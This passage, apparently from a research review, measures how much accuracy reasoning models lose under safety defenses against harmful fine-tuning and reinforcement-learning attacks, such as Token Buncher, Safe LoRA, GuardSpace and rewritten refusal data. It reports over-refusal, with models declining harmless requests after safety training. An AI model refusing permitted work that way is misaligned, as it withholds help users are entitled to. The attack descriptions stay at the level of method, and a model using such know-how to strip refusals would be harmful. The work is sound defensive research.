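Booster lowered accuracy by 17 to 26 points on MATH500, 13 to 23 on GSM8K, and 13 to 20 on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro result fits the 14-point loss that Hossain and colleagues found with default settings. Booster's developers mostly saw small gains on GSM8K, but their models learned much of their school mathematics after immunization. The models in the table already had strong mathematical skills that immunization could damage.

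Feng and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older defenses performed badly, and they ran them with default settings. Booster's default settings were aggressive, with 20 epochs of training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The study did not include a model trained the same way without Booster's penalty. Ordinary safety training can lower mathematics scores on its own, as it did in the experiments with o1-mini's answers, so the penalty may explain only part of the drop in accuracy with Booster.

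MMLU-Pro can badly understate a loss in mathematics. SEAM lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 10 points, from 57.2% to 47.1%, but it lowered the model's MATH500 score by 32 points and its GSM8K score by 53. The model could no longer solve most school mathematics problems.

### Token Buncher

Token Buncher lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average across the three models and three benchmarks, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 2.4. It also caused little over-refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 96.0% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, compared with 98.4% before immunization and 75.6% with Booster.

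Feng and colleagues designed Token Buncher to stop an attacker who uses reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for harmful answers instead of supplying examples of them. Reinforcement learning works only if the model's attempts differ, so that some earn more reward than others. Token Buncher therefore makes the model's answers to harmful questions as predictable as possible.

It measures predictability by entropy, which for the next token is

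$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where p(v) is the probability of token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient of the attacker's objective J satisfies

$$\|\nabla J\| \le C \sqrt{\bar{H}}$$

where H̄ is the average entropy of the model's answers and C is a constant. As the entropy approaches zero, the attacker's training signal disappears, whatever the reward.

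The defense uses reinforcement learning to reward the model more for lower-entropy answers to harmful questions and penalize it for departing from the original model's probabilities on 800 harmless questions from AlpacaEval. After an initial phase, every other training step on harmful questions adds a little random noise to the probabilities of unlikely tokens. If an attacker later pushes the model away from its refusals, these tokens become more likely, the noise grows, and the answers turn into nonsense.

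The harmless questions and the gentle training are probably much of the reason accuracy fell so little. Token Buncher trained the model for only 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It also used responses the model had written itself, which should change the model's usual way of writing less than training on someone else's answers would.

Its approach could still be risky for a reasoning model, which often needs to consider several ways to continue a solution. If the low entropy spread from harmful questions to mathematics problems, the model might commit too early to a wrong method. AlpacaEval's general requests may not be enough to prevent this. On creative tasks, at least, the immunized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept nearly the same entropy distribution as the original.

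Feng and colleagues also tested whether immunization makes a model gain less from later training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with and without Token Buncher, on 5,000 worked solutions to a number puzzle. Separately, they trained both versions on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. In both cases, the immunized model improved at about the same pace as the original.

The small accuracy loss applies to a defense against one kind of attack. For attackers who first fine-tune the model on harmful examples and then use reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues suggest adding part of SEAM's method, with a much gentler training recipe than the one that produced SEAM's large losses in the table.

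### One test on a reasoning model

Feng and colleagues also immunized the reasoning model R1-7B with Token Buncher. Its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 82.8% on MATH500 and from 74.0% to 75.8% on GSM8K. These gains are seven and nine problems out of 500, so they could easily be due to chance. The defense also worked against an attack with reinforcement learning, after which the immunized model's harmful score on the HarmBench requests was 11.5%, compared with 46.0% for the undefended model.

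This is encouraging, but the test was poorly suited to long reasoning. The study's standard settings limited mathematics answers to 4,000 tokens and used greedy decoding, which may also have lowered this model's scores in the SafeChain experiments. The original model's scores were suspiciously low, with a GSM8K score 18 points below its score in the tests by Li and colleagues. Many of the problems it got wrong were probably those that needed the longest traces. The model would have failed these both before and after immunization, so the test could not have detected damage to its ability to solve them.

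R1-7B may also be unusually robust. In experiments by Zhang, Loye and colleagues, it was the only model that refusals with empty thinking traces did not harm. Token Buncher's result on R1-7B is therefore weak evidence about other reasoning models.

There is even less evidence on Vaccine, Booster and TAR. Hossain and colleagues and Zloczower and colleagues both included Qwen3-8B, but neither study reports results on AIME, MATH500 or GPQA Diamond with long thinking traces. Feng and colleagues tested Booster only on chat models, which lost 17 to 26 points on MATH500. Those losses are a good reason to expect damage in a reasoning model too, but none of these studies measured it.

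## What does confining fine-tuning to safe directions cost?

The cost depends mostly on how a defense chooses the safe directions. In one comparison, undefended fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 17.4 points. The gain was 1.4 points with Safe LoRA and 16.4 with GuardSpace, a newer method. That test used chat models and short solutions. For long thinking traces, the main evidence comes from tests of the Safety-Direction Penalty. Two small models trained with it scored about 3 and 4 points lower on the science benchmark GPQA than they did after undefended fine-tuning.

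All these methods limit task training to protect safety. Other methods, such as the one in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025), limit safety training to protect reasoning.

### How Safe LoRA works

Safe LoRA needs two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, such as the chat and base versions of Llama-2. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones:

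$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

They treat V as a record of the safety training, although it also contains everything else the model learned between its base and chat versions, such as how to follow instructions. They hypothesize that fine-tuning damages safety when it moves the weights in directions unlike those in V.

The next step turns V into a projection matrix:

$$\hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

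Multiplying a layer's update ΔW by this matrix keeps the part that lies along the columns of V and removes the rest. Safe LoRA then measures how similar the update is to its own projection:

$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W, \hat{C}\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|\hat{C}\Delta W\|_F}$$

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds the products, so s is the cosine of the angle between them. If s is below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces the layer's update with the projection. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. The method needs no extra data or training and also works after full fine-tuning.

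By default, Hsu and colleagues use a shortcut that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute:

$$C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\|V\|_F}$$

This also rescales the directions it keeps, so it is not a true projection. It multiplies each direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is that direction's strength in V. Directions in which the aligned and unaligned models barely differ therefore almost vanish from the update, even if they are part of V.

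The exact formula has the opposite weakness. If V is square and invertible, it simplifies to the identity matrix, which removes nothing. Yet Hsu and colleagues found that the exact version made a harmfully fine-tuned Llama-2 much safer, so the matrix they computed can't have been the identity, perhaps because V wasn't invertible.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a layer has only two weights, which are (1, 1) in the unaligned model and (3, 1) in the aligned one. Then V = (2, 0), so the exact projection keeps the first component of any update and deletes the second.

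Suppose chat fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by (0.3, 0.4). The projection of this update onto V is (0.3, 0), and the similarity between the two is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This is above the threshold of 0.35 that Hsu and colleagues used for Llama-2 on dialogue summaries, so the layer keeps its whole update, including the part outside V.

Now suppose reasoning training changes the weights by (1, 4). The similarity is 1/√17, or about 0.24, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with (1, 0). This removes 16/17, or about 94%, of the update's squared length.

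The threshold makes the method close to all-or-nothing for each layer. For an exact projection, s is the length of the projected update divided by the length of the original. A layer with s below 0.35 therefore keeps less than 0.35², or about 12%, of its update's squared length, while a layer just above the threshold keeps its whole update.

The size of an update does not affect its similarity. An update of (3, 4), ten times larger than the chat update in the example, also has a similarity of 0.6 and is also kept whole. A reasoning update would lose a larger share only if it pointed in a different direction, which it might well do, since reasoning training teaches habits, such as checking and restarting a solution, that chat training mostly did not. Reasoning training also raised the average accuracy of s1.1-32B's parent model by 22.64 points, so removing even a modest share of that update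 could reduce accuracy more than removing most of a small chat update.

But there are reasons to doubt this hypothesis. Chat training often includes worked mathematics, in which case V would contain some directions that are useful for reasoning. V also depends on which models are subtracted. To protect a finished reasoning model, a developer could subtract the base model from it, but V would then contain the changes made by reasoning training, including any that weakened refusals.

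The available tests of Safe LoRA don't establish how much it reduces reasoning models' accuracy, because they use chat tasks or problems with short solutions. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), for example, fine-tunes four models on datasets that include GSM8K and BoolQ.

### Results on school mathematics

Safe LoRA lost less than a point on dialogue summaries but did much worse in one mathematics test. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own method, GuardSpace, by fine-tuning three chat models on GSM8K data mixed with harmful examples. (This team is separate from the other two led by a Zhang.) Each cell shows GSM8K accuracy, then the harmful score, both in percent.

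| Model | Before fine-tuning | Undefended LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.8 / 2.4 | 23.8 / 56.0 | 23.6 / 36.0 | 28.0 / 3.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 49.0 / 4.8 | 66.4 / 30.0 | 50.4 / 10.4 | 65.4 / 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 77.2 / 2.0 | 69.8 / 50.0 | 77.0 / 6.0 | 70.2 / 2.8 |

Safe LoRA's forgone gain on Qwen2 was 16 points. It seems to have cancelled most of the update, including both the useful and the harmful changes. It probably did the same on Gemma-2, but this helped there because fine-tuning had made the model worse at mathematics. On Llama-2, it preserved nearly all of the gain, but the model still gave harmful answers to more than a third of harmful requests. When the Llama-2 data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA's accuracy and harmful score were identical to those of undefended fine-tuning, which suggests that no layer fell below the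 threshold. A better threshold for each model might have given less extreme results.

Refusal-data mixing did better than Safe LoRA on Qwen2 by both measures, with 63.0% accuracy and a harmful score of 7.2%.

GuardSpace chooses its directions from the model's internal states instead of from a difference between two sets of weights. The researchers run harmful prompts through the model and record the inputs X that each layer receives. They then construct a matrix P that keeps only the input directions these prompts do not use, so that PX = 0. During fine-tuning, each layer computes

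$$(W' + BAP)X = W'X$$

where W′ is frozen and B and A are the trainable LoRA matrices. Whatever B and A learn, the layer's response to the recorded harmful inputs stays the same. GuardSpace also starts B and A from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, whereas ordinary LoRA starts with an update of zero.

The projector P provides most of the protection. Without it, Llama-2's harmful score rose from 3.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 28.6%. But accuracy differences on this model are not very reliable, since accuracy with undefended LoRA ranged from 22.4% to 27.2%, with no clear trend, as the share of harmful data varied.

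A projector built to protect refusals does not prevent fine-tuning from damaging a model's reasoning skills. On Gemma-2, GuardSpace's accuracy was about the same as that of undefended fine-tuning, so its forgone gain was close to zero, but the model still ended 7 points below its accuracy before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning disturbed reasoning skills the model already had.

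Long traces may also be harder for GuardSpace to handle. It records the model's states on harmful prompts, but a reasoning model passes through thousands more states as it thinks. X could include thinking traces, but traces about harmful requests share much of their language with traces about mathematics, so protecting them would probably leave fewer directions free for learning. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

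### Similar methods, very different costs

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested two methods related to Safe LoRA on more chat models. AsFT adds a training penalty that depends on how each update relates to an alignment direction. SafeDelta edits the update after training, keeping selected parts and compensating for any remaining loss of safety. The table shows percent accuracy after fine-tuning on mathematics, including results for the researchers' own method, WSR-Tune.

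| Model and benchmark | Undefended | AsFT | SafeDelta | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 41.2 | 19.7 | 19.8 | 39.0 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat, GSM8K | 45.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 49.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 69.8 | 36.6 | 64.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 67.3 | 71.6 | 66.9 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 21.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH | 12.1 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 13.7 |

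AsFT and SafeDelta cut accuracy by more than a third on all four Llama models but did little or no harm on Qwen2.5. Kim and colleagues do not list accuracy before fine-tuning alongside these results, so most of the losses could be either safety tax or forgone gain. Gemma-2 is an exception because it solved 77.2% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning in the GuardSpace study, so its 36.6% with AsFT almost certainly includes a loss of ability it already had.

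The GuardSpace study found no such damage from AsFT. Gemma-2 scored 74.2% with AsFT, and Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 2.2 points higher with it than with undefended LoRA. The GuardSpace study used LoRA, while Kim and colleagues compared the methods mainly with full fine-tuning, and both groups tested AsFT as a competitor to their own method. The settings evidently affect accuracy at least as much as the choice of method does.

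WSR-Tune, like GuardSpace, uses the model's internal states on harmful prompts. It rewrites each layer's weights in new coordinates based on those states, freezes the 10% of coefficients that matter most for refusing, and trains the rest. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced the average success rate of four kinds of harmful prompting from 20.8% to 6.9% and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Freezing the most important weights in the original coordinates reduced the success rate nearly as much, to 9.2%, and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so choosing what to freeze seems to account for most of the benefit.

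### Whether safety has directions of its own

A projection can protect safety without losing much useful learning only if harmful and useful learning go in different directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found no such separation in five Llama and Qwen models.

They computed V as Safe LoRA does and ranked its directions by strength. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, then kept only the part of the update that lay in the stronger half of V's directions. As a control, they did the same with directions from a random matrix. Each cell shows GSM8K accuracy in percent, then GPT-4o-mini's rating of harmfulness from 1 to 5.

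| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Half of V's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47 / 1.55 | 60 / 2.16 | 55 / 1.80 | 52 / 1.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 / 1.47 | 73 / 1.99 | 65 / 1.69 | 64 / 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74 / 1.30 | 81 / 1.96 | 75 / 1.60 | 75 / 1.48 |

On the 7B model, projecting onto V's directions preserved only one of the seven points gained in mathematics but nearly half of the increase in harmfulness. Projecting onto random directions preserved the same one-point gain and less of the increase in harmfulness. Any update along V's strongest directions seems to have a large effect on the model, whether useful or harmful.

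Some of the lost accuracy may come from the procedure itself. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept 99% of V's directions, the 3B model reached only 69%, compared with 73% for the full update. The weakest 1% of directions are unlikely to account for a third of the gain, so rounding errors or ordinary variation may be partly responsible.

They also measured the overlap between the main directions of different updates:

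$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\|Q_1^{\top}Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ main directions of two updates, and the directions within each set are orthogonal. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are orthogonal to each other and 1 if they span the same space. If each update has one direction, the overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the two, which is also the share of one update's squared length that a projection removes when it takes out the other's direction. At 45 degrees, removing the harmful direction would also remove half of the useful update's squared length.

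Every pair of updates overlapped more than random directions would. In the models' ordinary aligned versions, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. In versions the researchers trained specifically for safety, the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update. A projection that removes the main directions of harmful learning would therefore probably remove a good deal of mathematical learning too.

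Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that defenses based on linear subspaces are unlikely to suppress harm without a comparable loss of usefulness. This conclusion is convincing for projections built from V, but GuardSpace's results suggest it is too broad. The overlap measure compares the strongest directions, whereas GuardSpace trains in input directions that harmful prompts hardly use. The measure also ignores sign, so two updates that push the weights in opposite directions can overlap completely. However, neither study used long traces, and training for reasoning might need more directions than training on GSM8K does.

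### Neurons that serve both purposes

Individual neurons provide further evidence of entanglement. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that respond more strongly when a model refuses a harmful request. To find them, the researchers compared the model's activity on each request with its activity on a slightly reworded version that it was sure to refuse. They then set those neurons' activations to zero.

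Switching off the neurons that supported refusal raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 13.26 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19 points. Mathematics accuracy fell by 18.19 points with the refusal neurons off, compared with 7.32 points with the random neurons off. So the neurons that supported refusal also mattered more than average for mathematics.

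A defense that freezes these neurons would not necessarily lower accuracy by 18 points, because freezing stops them from changing but lets them keep working. The model would still have the mathematical skill they already support, though it might find new mathematics harder to learn. The random neurons are also an imperfect control. Neurons that respond strongly to refusals may be very active in general, and switching off very active neurons could damage almost any ability.

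Yan and colleagues also found that the content of the reasoning data affects how often a model gives harmful answers. They fine-tuned eight models on two versions of the same mathematics data, with reasoning of similar length. One version contained shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it, and the other avoided them. Training on the version with shortcuts raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, while training on the other version lowered it in five. Removing shortcuts from the data might let a developer use a weaker constraint, although the study did not combine the two.

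### A penalty tested on long traces

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a constraint applied during training on long traces. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a collection of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The responses averaged 2,408 tokens, and none of the examples was meant to be harmful.

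The Safety-Direction Penalty acts on the model's internal states. To find a safety direction in each layer, the researchers paired 520 harmful requests with a standard refusal and with a compliant answer. They averaged the difference between the model's states at the end of the two versions and scaled it to length 1. During fine-tuning, they measured how far each layer's state h had moved along this direction S:

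$$d = (h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{original}})\cdot S$$

They then added the squared movement, averaged over a set M of layers, to the ordinary training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M} d_\ell^{\,2}$$

The constant γ sets the penalty's strength and was 0.5 in the main experiments. Unlike a projection, the penalty discourages movement without preventing it. It also constrains only one direction per layer, out of 2,048 in the 3B model and 3,584 in the 7B model, so one might expect it to interfere very little with learning.

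Zhu and colleagues penalized layers whose states had changed more on harmful requests than on harmless ones. For the 7B model, five layers were enough. For the 3B model, penalizing seven layers reduced the harmful score only from 20.3% to 18.7%, because the states of later layers kept changing. They had to extend the penalty to 14 layers. But when they extended the 7B penalty from five layers to nine, the harmful score rose from 11.3% to 19.3%.

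### How strongly reasoning and safety conflict

Zhu and colleagues also calculated a reasoning direction to explain why reasoning training weakens refusals. It points from the model's states on wrong solutions to its states on correct ones. They compared it with the safety direction using a cosine adjusted for internal states varying much more in some directions than in others.

The cosine was negative from layer 10 onward in the 3B model and from layer 4 onward in the 7B model, so moving toward better reasoning would mean moving slightly away from refusal. Its typical magnitude was only about 0.13, so most of the movement was unrelated to the safety direction. But in the last three layers of the 7B model, the cosine was around −0.7.

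These numbers may reflect writing style as well as reasoning. The correct solutions came from reference answers, while the model wrote the wrong ones, so the reasoning direction could partly capture the difference in style between the two.

The link to behavior is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues report that requests whose states moved further from the safety direction became more likely to get harmful answers, with rank correlations of 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model. But they count movement away from safety as negative, so the correlations should be negative unless they reversed the sign of the change in harmfulness.

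### What the penalty cost

All figures are percentages. The AIME figures are averages over eight runs.

| Model | Harmful score | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B original | 10.0 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B undefended | 20.3 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| 3B with penalty | 10.0 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B original | 13.3 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B undefended | 25.3 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
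| 7B with penalty | 11.3 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

The penalty brought the harmful score back to about its original level in both models. Compared with undefended fine-tuning, the 3B model answered 12 fewer of the 448 GPQA questions correctly, and the 7B model answered 20 fewer. Zhu and colleagues ran GPQA only once per model, so either difference alone could be due to chance. On AIME, the 3B model scored lower and the 7B model scored higher.

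A further experiment makes a small loss on GPQA more believable. Zhu and colleagues trained the 3B model with six penalty strengths, and all six versions scored below the undefended model, by 2.7 points on average. However, the results did not vary consistently with penalty strength. The weakest penalty, a fiftieth of the default, gave a lower harmful score than the default (7.7%) and higher scores on GPQA and both AIME tests. It did worse only on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge.

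Safety recovers less fully than the harmful scores suggest. The judge classed 270 of the 3B model's 300 responses to harmful requests as refusals, but 181 of these were repetitive reasoning loops, 56 of which contained some harmful material. Only 89 responses were clear refusals, almost all after some thinking.

The 7B model became safer partly because it thought at length less often. After undefended fine-tuning, it wrote a thinking trace for 60% of harmful requests, and 39% of the responses with traces were harmful. With the penalty, it wrote a trace for only 18% of harmful requests, but the responses with traces were no safer, with 42% harmful. Writing fewer traces could lower accuracy if it also happened on mathematics problems. The 7B model's AIME scores show no sign of this, but Zhu and colleagues report trace rates only for harmful requests.

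The larger problem is that the fine-tuning did little to improve the models, even without the penalty. The 7B model gained 2.4 points on GPQA and 0.4 on AIME 2024 but lost 2.9 on AIME 2025. Because there was no large gain for the penalty to block, the test provides little evidence of how much it would reduce accuracy in training that turns a chat model into a strong reasoning model.

Qwen2.5-14B learned more in the same study, gaining 6 to 8 points on GPQA in two undefended runs. Its refusals did not weaken, so Zhu and colleagues had no reason to apply the penalty. Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B did not become more harmful either, though Ministral's GPQA accuracy fell from 41.5% to 19.0% even without a defense.

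Zhu and colleagues also did not compare their penalty with other defenses under the same conditions. Running Safe LoRA and GuardSpace on the same 10,000 traces would show whether the large difference between them on GSM8K also appears when a model is trained to reason at length.

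## Does safety data in the model's own words avoid the loss?

Safety data in the model's own words often avoids at least a large part of the loss. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues had the reasoning model s1.1-7B rewrite the DirectRefusal examples, then trained it on the rewritten versions. Its average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 48.7%, whereas training on the originals lowered it to 18.5%. In another study, nine models trained on refusals they had written from scratch lost at most 1 point each. But rewriting probably also made the examples more varied, which may account for some of the benefit. With STAR-1, a dataset whose refusals already varied, rewriting recovered only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost.

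### Why unfamiliar text could damage reasoning

In most safety datasets for reasoning models, the thinking traces come from another model, usually a larger one. Xie and colleagues conjecture that the safety tax results from this distribution shift, the gap between the training text and what the model being trained would write itself.

Perplexity measures the gap before any training takes place. For a text of n tokens, it is

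$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token y_t after the request x and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. A perplexity of 7 means that it was as unsure, on average, as if it had been choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.35 for Qwen3-1.7B on STAR-1, but only 1.55 on safety data that the model had written itself.

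Supervised training makes each token in the data more likely, with larger updates for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. The two perplexities correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.65, which give gradients of about 0.86 and 0.35. These updates change weights that the model also uses for mathematics, so it may begin its reasoning traces differently, or end them sooner, on questions unrelated to safety.

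Some shift is unavoidable, because the model has to learn to refuse. Lee and colleagues separate this part from the rest:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

Here p is the distribution of the model's own answers to a request, and r is the distribution of answers in the safety data. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. A filter accepts only safe answers, α is the share of the model's answers that pass it, and p⁺ is the distribution of those that pass. If the model answers safely one time in ten, the first term is about 2.3 no matter who writes the safety data. The second term is zero only when the data match the model's own safe answers. Lee and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence does not by itself guarantee higher accuracy after training.

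### Rewriting existing safety data

In their method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), Xie and colleagues ask the model to rewrite each trace and each answer from a safety dataset separately, in its own words. They reject a rewrite if it exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains comments on the task, such as "here's a rewrite". They keep the original text when they reject a rewrite, so some unfamiliar text can remain. They then train the model as they would on the original dataset, with full fine-tuning and the same learning rate and number of epochs as in *Safety Tax*.

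They tested DGR on DirectRefusal, with its single fixed sentence of thinking, and on two datasets with longer traces.

**STAR-1** began as about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources, which Wang, Tu and colleagues reduced to 41,000 by removing near-duplicates. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with a written safety policy for that type of harm, and it produced a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. The researchers then took the 2,368 examples with full marks on all three and cut them to 1,000, balanced across topics and sources.

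**R1-ACT** has 859 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Each trace restates the problem and judges whether the request is harmful before working on a solution. For a harmful request, the trace ends with a fixed statement that no further consideration is necessary, and the answer is empty.

The table gives s1.1-7B's accuracy and its harmful score on BeaverTails, both as percentages. The tests allowed only 5,000 tokens per response, and the untrained model's MMLU-Pro score is oddly low.

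| Training data | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 4.8 |
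| R1-ACT, original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 39.9 |

Rewriting the safety data in the model's own words recovered 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. It did little harm to safety. The clearest drop was with DirectRefusal on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where the share of safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2%.

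The gain with STAR-1 is hardly larger than the variation between runs. When Xie and colleagues changed "This is" to "Below is" in the prompt for rewriting DirectRefusal, average accuracy after training dropped by 2.2 points and MATH500 accuracy by 7.4. The STAR-1 gain was also uneven, as accuracy rose by 10.1 points on MATH500 but fell by 3.4 on MMLU-Pro.

Rewriting also helped a larger model, s1.1-32B. Its average, calculated with AIME 2024 in place of MMLU-Pro, fell from 68.4% to 47.0% after training on the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% after training on the rewritten version. The model scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on the original data, but Huang and colleagues had measured 48.8% with the same dataset and apparently the same recipe, so exact figures from single runs deserve some caution.

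In a further test, s1.1-7B lost no accuracy when Xie and colleagues trained it on the rewritten DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that needs less memory. Its accuracy averaged 59.2%, and 98.7% of its answers to harmful requests were safe. It is unclear how much the rewriting contributed, because the comparison run on the original data looks faulty. That run's scores on three safety tests matched the untrained model's to the decimal.

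### Familiar text or varied text?

Rewriting helped most with the two datasets that repeat a sentence. DirectRefusal has the same trace a thousand times, and R1-ACT has the same closing statement in every harmful example. Since the model rewrote each trace separately, it presumably produced many different versions of these sentences. In one example, "I should not answer this question!" became "For safety, I must not answer this question." STAR-1 didn't have this repetition, which could be why it gained so little.

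The published samples also cast doubt on whether the rewritten traces are closer to the model's own thinking. A STAR-1 trace that began "Okay, so the user is asking" became a short summary with the labels "Safety Decision" and "Response Plan". This shows how the model paraphrases a text, which may differ from how it thinks when a user sends it a request. An R1-ACT trace changed in a similar way, from tentative thinking to a flat statement of refusal, yet R1-ACT accuracy doubled. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train the model on a thousand varied refusals of the same length written by a different model.

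Xie and colleagues ran two further experiments with DirectRefusal to examine the link between distribution shift and accuracy. They measured the shift by comparing the trained model's answers to MATH500 problems with the original model's, using two measures of shared words and phrases and two of meaning. In the first experiment, they trained on 100, 300 and 600 original examples. As the number rose, similarity to the original model fell and accuracy dropped from 56.6% to 16.4%. In the second, they trained on 600 examples each time and raised the share of rewritten ones from none to all. Similarity mostly rose, and accuracy climbed from 29.0% to 66.4%.

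This evidence for the hypothesis is weaker than it looks. More examples also meant more training, and a larger share of rewritten examples also meant fewer copies of the fixed sentence. The one condition common to both experiments, 600 original examples, gave 16.4% accuracy in the first and 29.0% in the second, with no explanation for the difference. The similarity measure also partly measures accuracy, because a model that refuses a mathematics problem gives a response that is both wrong and unlike the original model's.

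Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on ten original examples from each dataset. The average share of safe answers on three tests rose from 38.3% to 89.3% with DirectRefusal, 98.2% with STAR-1 and 88.4% with R1-ACT. They conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. Training on ten examples might reduce accuracy much less than training on a thousand, but they report no reasoning scores for these models. The models also over-refused heavily, answering only 30% to 52% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which merely sound dangerous. Before this training, the model answered all of them.

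### Refusals the model writes from scratch

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, avoids paraphrasing. They put an instruction before each harmful request: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal. Harmless requests go to the model without the instruction. A safety classifier removes unsafe responses, and the researchers train the model on the rest. They pair each refusal with the original request so that the model learns to refuse without the instruction.

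The instruction is essential. When the researchers left it out, they kept only requests that the model already answered safely in all five attempts, and training on these did not make Qwen3-8B any safer.

Lee and colleagues took their requests from SafeChain, so comparing the two datasets mainly shows the effect of changing the responses. The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH500 and GPQA, followed by the harmful score on HarmBench.

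| Model | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Harmful score, before → ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 68.4 → 40.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 | 60.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 52.7 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 77.2 | 38.2 → 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 35.1 → 9.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.6 | 79.1 | – | 82.1 | 29.9 → 6.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7 | 79.8 | – | 82.9 | 35.7 → 10.5 |
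| R1-1.5B | 53.8 | 53.5 | 52.2 | 57.3 | 67.3 → 53.0 |
| R1-7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 | 57.0 → 40.2 |
| R1-8B | 67.7 | 64.1 | 64.5 | 67.6 | 52.3 → 27.1 |

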